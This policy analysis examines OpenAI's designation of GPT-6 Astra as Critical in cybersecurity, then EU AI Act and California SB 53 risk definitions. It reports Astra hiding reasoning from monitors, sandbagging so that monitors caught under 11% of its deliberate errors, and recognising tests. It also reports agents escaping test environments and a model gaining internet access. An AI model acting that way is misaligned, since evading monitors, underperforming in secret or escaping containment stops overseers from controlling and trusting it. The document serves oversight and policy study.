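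At a briefing that day, OpenAI stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, Axios reported. That may be true of the programme as a whole, but in September OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to make its training systems more secure. An embarrassing breach might have caused much of the delay even without a safety framework, so most of the delay can't confidently be credited to the Critical threshold.

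OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once it had new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and on 3 September it began to release the model. The classification was no longer precautionary, because OpenAI now believed that Astra had the ability, whereas before it had only been unable to rule this out.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

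By the time OpenAI tested Astra, the automated tests it had used for the High threshold in cybersecurity were no longer useful. OpenAI retired two of them because models scored too well, and adopted four harder public tests and two of its own.

One of the public tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the flaw and the change that fixed it, but no working attack. It then earns credit for up to 16 steps, from crashing the program to making it run any code the model supplies. The model has five attempts at each flaw and receives full credit if any of them reaches the last step. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried.

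OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, which dated from 2023. It then recalled a different V8 flaw from 2024 and used that one to take control. The result still shows a dangerous skill, because a real attacker could use any flaw that works. But it partly reflects memory, which wouldn't help with a flaw that nobody has found yet.

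OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported that Astra achieved full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. Astra also found two zero-day vulnerabilities during the test and used them in its attacks. These discoveries are stronger evidence than the scores, since Astra could not have read about flaws that nobody had reported.

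OpenAI's charts show results for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not for the ordinary product. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the released version blocked exploit creation and allowed only defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws.

The most important evidence came from tests in which experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, under the conditions described in the previous section. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a complete attack. When the browser opened a prepared web page, Astra's code escaped the sandbox, which is meant to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take full control.

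### Are a browser and an operating system "many" systems?

All the evidence that OpenAI published on 1 September concerns exploits, so the company presumably relied on the exploit criterion for Critical, which requires success against "many" hardened critical systems. The evidence covers one operating system, one browser and the JavaScript engine of a browser. OpenAI doesn't name the browser in the expert tests, so the engine may be part of that same browser.

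OpenAI showed success against two or three systems. To conclude that the model could succeed against "many", it had to assume that the same skill would work elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable, because skilled people have attacked browsers and operating systems for decades and their makers spend heavily on defence, so much other software is probably easier to break. Hospitals, banks and power companies also run browsers and operating systems. But some critical systems use secret code or unusual hardware, and success against a browser is weaker evidence that the model could break those.

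Irregular tested a wider range of targets and got mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no known path to success. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and it found and exploited several zero-days. However, most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Astra's results on public tests also varied widely. According to Android Central, it scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits.

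Those failures suggest that Astra can't break into every system, but they don't show that it is below Critical. A model can fail four hard challenges out of five and still break into many systems, and an attacker with more time might get further than Irregular did. The published evidence shows that Astra can build complete attacks on some of the best-defended software in the world. OpenAI had to judge whether that amounts to "many" systems, and it decided against its own commercial interest.

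### Did OpenAI halt development?

The 2025 framework committed OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until the company had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI has not described any point at which it stopped all work on Astra. On 7 August it paused the work that fell short of its new security requirements, but some training and testing continued. OpenAI can argue that it kept its commitment, because the duty to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and it did not decide that Astra had done so until about 1 September. By then it had stricter requirements. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that safeguards for a Critical cyber model must robustly prevent malicious users from building exploits or running whole attacks with the model, and must quickly detect and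 contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself.

This reading is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI does at High. In biology, OpenAI applies all of its High safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached that level. If it had applied the same rule to Astra, it would have halted development on 7 August until it had specified the Critical standard. The partial pause was a weaker response than precautionary classification would have required, though it may well have been the better policy, since safety research on Astra needed the model to keep running.

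Outsiders also can't check the order of events. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August under requirements that it has described only in general terms, and it has published no separate document called a Critical standard. Outsiders know that new controls existed by then, but they can't tell what OpenAI had written down as sufficient, or when it did so.

The update wasn't ready when OpenAI designated Astra, so OpenAI used the April 2025 text, which still had no list of security controls for Critical. OpenAI didn't strictly break a promise, because it had only said "expect". The delay still mattered, because the point of writing a standard early is to have it before the company has a finished product waiting for approval.

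### Why OpenAI thought its safeguards were enough

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To guard against malicious users, Astra refuses harmful requests, automated classifiers scan for cyber abuse, and staff investigate suspicious accounts afterwards. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to users it considers higher-risk and limits access to the most advanced abilities.

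The layers matter because refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker for long. Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's tests was 91.5%. At that rate, it would refuse all of ten independent attempts only about 41% of the time (0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI chose difficult test requests, so the true figure could be higher or lower. OpenAI also runs a separate test in which a model succeeds only if it resists every attempt in a series. Astra did better on this test than earlier models, even against attackers that OpenAI had not used in training.

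OpenAI relies on training and monitoring to guard against harmful actions by the model itself. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Astra never looked for a way around an automated reviewer that had blocked something it was trying to do.

OpenAI also added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever anyone outside the company uses it with tools, and that can stop a task. ChatGPT may then ask the user to approve the action, while tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface just end. Axios reported that OpenAI warned this could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI estimated that monitoring inside the company added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

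The system card gives reasons to doubt the monitors. They rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and Astra controls what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning but not its actions. OpenAI didn't tell it to hide anything, yet the monitor caught fewer attacks than when Astra hadn't been told about the monitor. In some successful attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack on the decoy, but in a different test, a monitor with the same access didn't rate Astra's sabotage of some code suspicious enough to flag.

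AISI tested how easily Astra could avoid this kind of monitoring. It gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any reasoning, and measured difficulty by how long a person would need. Astra solved problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes half the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the same success rate on problems that would take 3.6 minutes. Astra also obeyed instructions about what to put in its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. So Astra can do more reasoning than Sol without writing it out, and has more control over the reasoning it does write.

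AISI concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra does so. It had limited time and couldn't finish its tests of Astra as an agent, and it warned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems before. These results are about whether the safeguards work, not whether Astra is Critical. They are still awkward for OpenAI, which released the model with monitoring as a second line of defence while reporting that it had become harder to monitor.

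OpenAI responds that it got these results mostly by telling Astra to misbehave, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions when nobody tells it to. That distinction is fair, but it makes the tests of Astra's good behaviour more important. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in those tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

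In August, OpenAI described new network controls designed so that a single compromise would not be enough to let a model reach the internet. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The incident doesn't show that the released version of Astra was unsafe, but it gives reason to doubt that OpenAI's safeguards during development were already sufficient when it designated Astra. A Critical model requires sufficient safeguards during development as well as after release.

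### When the model recognises the test, and the developer marks it

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide its abilities. It gave Astra 400 multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge and told it to underperform. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor detected nearly all of that model's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

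This weakens the findings that rest on low scores, which are that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. It doesn't weaken the finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, because a model can't fake a working exploit by trying less hard. OpenAI has reported no sign that Astra underperformed in the biology or self-improvement tests. The remedy in its framework is to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do, but somebody still has to decide how far above the measured score that estimate should be.

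Astra can also detect when it is being assessed. OpenAI found cases in which the model reasoned about how testers would grade or monitor it, and sometimes acted on that reasoning in ways that undermined the test. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model has detected that it is being tested.

As automated tests saturate, the decision depends more on the judgment of the people making it. An indicative threshold is useful largely because the company chose it before seeing the result. This safeguard is weaker when OpenAI retires old tests and sets preliminary thresholds for new ones, and weakest in an expert study, where the experts decide afterwards how impressive an attack was. Outside testers help, but OpenAI promises to use them only when it thinks a release warrants outside testing and such testing is "available and feasible".

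How OpenAI organises its own experts is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, shortly before the decision on Astra. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if OpenAI is right, outsiders cannot easily tell how many people examined the evidence, or how free they were to disagree with the leadership.

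### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its framework to cover training as well as release. It does not seem to have published a revised version by 18 November, eleven weeks after Astra's designation. By then, OpenAI had also designated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical.

OpenAI has published parts of what a new version might contain. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

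OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it now thinks frontier training should happen without live internet access. OpenAI tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training systems. It has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, as IT之家 reported.

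Reviewing a model before employees can use it fills a gap in the 2025 framework, which mostly ties decisions to public release. OpenAI has already withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the post says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, whereas under the 2025 framework the group assesses every covered release. If the rewritten framework keeps that wording, a model could pass through the earlier stages without the group examining it, even though a Critical model is already dangerous at those stages.

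## What do "systemic risk" and "high-risk" mean in EU law?

In the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" classifies AI systems by what people use them for, while "systemic risk" concerns the most capable general-purpose models. Neither term means the same as OpenAI's "High" capability level. The systemic-risk rules lead to something like a capability threshold, though, because they require developers to decide how much dangerous capability they will accept in a model.

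### High-risk systems

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if someone uses it for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A small CV-ranking program trained on a laptop can therefore be high-risk. Astra's ability to attack a browser doesn't make it high-risk. If a bank built a credit-scoring service on Astra, the service would be high-risk, and would remain so if the bank switched to a model that couldn't hack anything.

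Many of the duties also reflect this focus on use. Before using an Annex III system, some organisations will have to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). That duty begins on 2 December 2027. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems to the same date, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

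### What makes a risk systemic

Only a general-purpose AI model can have systemic risk. Such a model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both conditions but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose.

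The Commission counts computer code as text, so a model that writes exploits could pass the rough test. But if it could do almost nothing else, it would be as narrow as the transcription model and would probably fall outside these rules, however dangerous it was.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the companies and customers that depend on the model. Unlike OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the Act's definition sets no minimum number of deaths or minimum cost.

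High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Like "frontier model", the term is relative to other models, and the European Commission confirms that it does not mean a fixed level of ability, as OpenAI's thresholds do. If every leading model became much better at hacking next year, several might cross from High to Critical under OpenAI's thresholds, but the group of models with high-impact capabilities could stay the same.

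### The compute presumption

Because a developer would find it hard to compare its model with every rival, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still has this figure, although the Commission must change it when necessary to keep up with the technology.

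"Cumulative" compute includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of private training data, even data the developer discarded. If the developer generated 100 examples and kept the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count safety tests, failed experiments that only taught its researchers something, or the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities it then passed on to a smaller one (distillation). A distilled model can therefore be much more capable than one would expect from its official compute figure.

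For many language models, a developer can estimate the compute of the main run with a formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The formula works because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

Suppose two companies plan to build models called Alder and Birch. The models are the same size, but Alder's developer will train it on slightly more text.

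| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 18 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Estimated compute | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Range with an error of 30% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Yes | No |
| Duty to notify the Commission | Within two weeks | None yet |

The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Both ranges in the table include 10²⁵, so either model's true figure could be on the other side of that threshold. An error of this size hardly matters for a model trained with fifty times as much compute, but it makes the classification of Alder and Birch rather arbitrary.

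Companies allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. Once Alder's developer knows that the model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks to report its estimate and explain how it reached the figure, even if training hasn't finished.

Birch's developer has to keep counting the compute it uses. If it later uses another 5 × 10²³ FLOP for fine-tuning and private training data, the total will reach about 1.01 × 10²⁵, and the developer will have to notify the Commission too. The fine-tuning might make Birch better at programming or only more polite, but the compute total would be the same either way.

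### Disputing the presumption

When Alder's developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category. Its most promising argument is that Alder is much less capable than the most advanced models. The developer has the burden of proof and would need evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the compute threshold, which should help the developer's case because Alder is only just above it.

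In the European Commission's view, a model with strong refusals and good monitoring still poses systemic risks, and its developer must keep assessing and reducing them. OpenAI similarly separates capability from safeguards when it assigns a level.

The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If it accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects the argument, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. Even after the Commission accepts, the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially, for example because a new training method makes Alder much more capable than expected.

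### Designation below the line

A model below 10²⁵ FLOP can still have systemic risk. If better data let Birch match the best models, Birch would by definition have high-impact capabilities, and the duties would apply. But only compute figures currently trigger the duty to notify, so the Commission might not find out about these capabilities from the developer.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It must show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The first criteria are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the training compute, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. Later criteria include the model's autonomy,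 the tools it can use and how many businesses use it. The Commission can consider evidence about hacking ability under these criteria, but they set no level that would lead to designation.

A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but the request must be based on reasons that have arisen since the decision.

### When someone else modifies the model

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Alder, that would be roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A security firm could train Alder on thousands of hacking exercises with 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of the original compute, and remain far below the limit. That training might be enough to improve Alder's hacking ability from mediocre to good.

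If Alder's own developer did the same training, the Commission would treat the resulting model as the same model at a later stage. Alder's legal status wouldn't change, but the developer would have to keep assessing the risks. By the same reasoning, the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested would count as one model in EU law, even though the later one was clearly better at attacking networks.

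### What the Code of Practice requires

Once a model has systemic risk, its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk.

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Only its Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk. The chapter names four risks that developers must address:

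- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop a model
- harmful manipulation

OpenAI's tracked categories only partly match this list, since OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 and has no High or Critical level for nuclear risk. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

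For each risk, the developer defines risk tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and be in place before the developer needs them. The developer also writes acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether it can tolerate the risk at each tier. The developer should release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable.

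A developer might define three tiers for cyber offence. The lowest could cover a model that explains known attacks to beginners, the next a model that exploits known flaws by itself, and the highest a model that builds zero-day exploits for hardened targets. "Measurable" means the developer also needs a way to tell the tiers apart, such as success on at least 10 of 20 exploit tasks. The developer might then decide that it can release a middle-tier model to the public, but a highest-tier model only to people whose identity it has checked.

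The acceptance criteria must include a safety margin, like the buffer that the Carnegie Endowment recommended for voluntary commitments. The developer in this example could treat a model as having reached the highest tier once it solves seven tasks instead of ten.

### Who draws the capability lines

The Act and the Code determine which models need risk tiers and which kinds of harm the tiers must cover, but the developer decides where each tier begins and how much risk is acceptable. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore both follow their own tiers, yet one could release its model while the other withheld it. OpenAI and other developers have had to fit their existing thresholds into this structure.

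This gives the rules some flexibility. EU lawmakers agreed on the Act in 2024, when no model could complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated network, so a precise definition of dangerous hacking written that year might already be useless. Developers can also design tests for abilities that the Commission has never seen.

An obvious objection is that developers assess themselves. CSET considers it critical that developers set the limits in advance, so that they can't quietly accept more risk just before a profitable launch. But a company could still choose a lenient limit at the start. Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign groups and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to develop the ability to check claims about compute and test results.

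Developers must send their safety frameworks, along with a report on each model, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Its officials can ask why a tier starts where it does. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says the Act requires outside experts to test very capable models. OpenAI's own promise to use outside testers is weaker than the requirement she describes. In 2025 the Commission planned to make some allowance because few such testers existed and their methods might be inconsistent.

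### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list either.

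The Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it has the same legal duties under the Act and must show that it meets them in some other way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that it may send such companies more questions and ask more often for access to their models. If it fines a signatory, it can reduce the amount to reflect the company's efforts under the Code.

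### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and fine them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 must make it comply with the rules by 2 August 2027.

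The AI Office has a new enforcement team of 38, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). A team of that size can read safety frameworks and ask good questions, but it would struggle to repeat the tests behind them, some of which required skilled people and a lot of computing power.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. One set of requests concerned security, outside testing and how companies monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their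 training data.

The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and attacked other organisations. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, a problem that OpenAI and AISI had found with Astra. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

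Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Code is less strict, since it lets a developer release a model with dangerous abilities if the developer can show that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. OpenAI justified releasing Astra in the same way.

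Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the answers. It had not fined either company.

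A case might depend on whether the Act covers what happens inside a laboratory. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies to these incidents. In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as starting with the main training run and expects developers to manage systemic risks from then on. The argument that the Act applies is stronger if the agents ran on versions of a model that was already on sale, and weaker if the company never sold the model. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

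## How do US laws define catastrophic risk and the models they cover?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that share one definition of catastrophic risk. Unlike the EU's definition of systemic risk, it sets a minimum scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers only harm caused in one of three ways, and a cyberattack that a person closely directs fits none of them. The federal government had its own definition of a dangerous model until January 2025, and since then it has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements.

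California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Which models and companies California covers

California's SB 53 applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so Alder and Birch, the two invented models near the EU threshold, would fall far below it. By the formula used for them, a model with 300 billion parameters would cross California's threshold at about 56 trillion training tokens.

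The compute total under SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The European Commission has explained whether developers should count private training data and failed experiments, but SB 53 mentions neither.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to meet the definition, so it can have duties before the model is finished. A company that downloads someone else's model and fine-tunes it probably isn't one, because the definition refers to compute that the company itself has used or plans to use.

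None of this depends on what the model can do. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations could be as good at hacking as Astra and still fall outside the law. California, unlike the Commission, has no power to designate a model below the compute threshold. The Legislature accepted in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that California might then need more legislation.

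By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour thresholds based on compute and revenue over ones based on capability, since nobody can test a model's hacking ability before training it.

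The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $4 billion from investors and $80 million in sales would not count as large, even if it had trained the most capable model in the country.

### The definition, element by element

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable and material risk that a company will "materially contribute" to harm by developing, storing, using or releasing a frontier model. The company doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm. Storing a model can create this risk even if the company never releases it, because someone could steal the weights.

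The harm must reach the minimum scale in a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

- Weapons: it gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Unsupervised conduct: it acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
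- Evading control: it evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an attack on a hospital group that killed 30 patients and seriously injured 25 would meet the casualty threshold. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, by comparison, starts at thousands of people.

Property can be tangible or intangible. If a model destroyed the only copy of a drug company's research, for example, the value of the research would count towards the $1 billion. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count, even if it results from such a loss.

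SB 53 doesn't define "single incident". If a model used one flaw to lock the files of 400 companies over a weekend, costing each company $3 million, that would presumably be one incident with $1.2 billion in damage. If the model attacked the same companies one at a time over two years, using different methods, the total damage would be the same, but a court might well treat the attacks as 400 separate incidents, each far below the law's damage threshold.

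One of the definition's three exclusions covers information that people can already get, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the existing source, but not a rival's chatbot, so rivals' new models don't change the baseline as they can under Meta's and Amazon's thresholds. The exclusion applies only to information, so it might cover a model that repeats a published exploit, but not one that uses the exploit to break into a hospital's network.

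The other exclusions cover lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### One cyberattack, with and without supervision

If an attacker used a frontier model to break into a card payment processor's network and destroy its records, causing $1.5 billion in damage, the harm would be large enough to meet the damage threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. Whether the definition covered the attack would then depend on whether the attacker or the model was in control.

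In one version, a criminal works with the model for three weeks. She chooses which company to attack, reads the results every evening and tells the model what to try next. Her supervision is clearly meaningful, so this is not unsupervised conduct. The model hasn't helped to make one of the listed weapons, and it has followed her instructions throughout. If she used deceptive prompts to get past its training to refuse, one could argue that the model evaded its developer's control, but it seems more natural to say that she did. The attack therefore falls outside the definition, even if the model supplied nearly all the skill.

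In another version, she types one sentence naming the company and doesn't look again until the records are gone. Choosing a target is a human decision, but it is hard to describe it as oversight, intervention or supervision of what the model did next, so this attack is covered.

| Who directs the attack | Weapons | Unsupervised conduct | Evading control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person guides each step | No | No | Probably not |
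| People approve a few main decisions | No | Depends on "meaningful" | Probably not |
| A person only sets the goal | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Nobody asked for the attack | No | Yes | Yes, if the model escaped its developer's or user's control |

The second row resembles the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points. SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful". The operators probably exercised meaningful oversight if they studied what Claude had found and sometimes changed the plan, but probably didn't if they approved every request without reading it. The law lists oversight, intervention and supervision as alternatives, so a meaningful amount of any one seems enough to exclude an attack from the definition.

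The person overseeing the model here may be the criminal, and her attention makes the attack more likely to succeed, even though people usually recommend human oversight to make AI safer. It is also unclear whether the developer's staff count as human overseers. If an employee watched the attack through the company's monitoring system and failed to stop it, the developer might argue that a human had been overseeing the model.

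The definition concerns risk, however, so a developer has to consider what might happen. If a model can run a whole attack alone, it is foreseeable that someone will let it, even if most criminals prefer to supervise. The gap matters most for a model that makes skilled attackers far more productive but can't work without them. Such a model could contribute to billions of dollars in damage without its cyberattack risk counting as catastrophic under SB 53.

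The gap also affects what developers must report. A frontier developer has to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The unsupervised attack on the payments company would qualify, but the supervised one would not. Three other kinds of incident also count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
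- A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Lawmakers may have thought that criminal law already deals with people who direct cyberattacks, but that there is nobody obvious to prosecute when a model acts unsupervised. If so, they didn't apply the same reasoning to weapons, where a model's expert-level help to a terrorist counts however closely he supervises it. The Legislature's findings also list AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", which seems to include attacks that people direct.

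### What developers must publish

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

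A large developer must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks from using its models internally. One subject is "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and these thresholds may have several tiers. Another is applying safeguards based on those assessments.

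SB 53 sets no capability threshold or minimum level of protection. A developer could set its weapons threshold as high as a model that can replace an entire state weapons laboratory and still meet the requirement to describe its approach. But once a developer has published a framework, failing to comply with it is a violation, so the state can enforce promises that used to be voluntary.

The company can change those promises, and nothing in SB 53 prevents it from weakening them. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

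Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers can remove details from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

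### False statements and penalties

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. For example, a large developer would break this rule if it announced that it had run every test its framework requires when it had knowingly skipped two.

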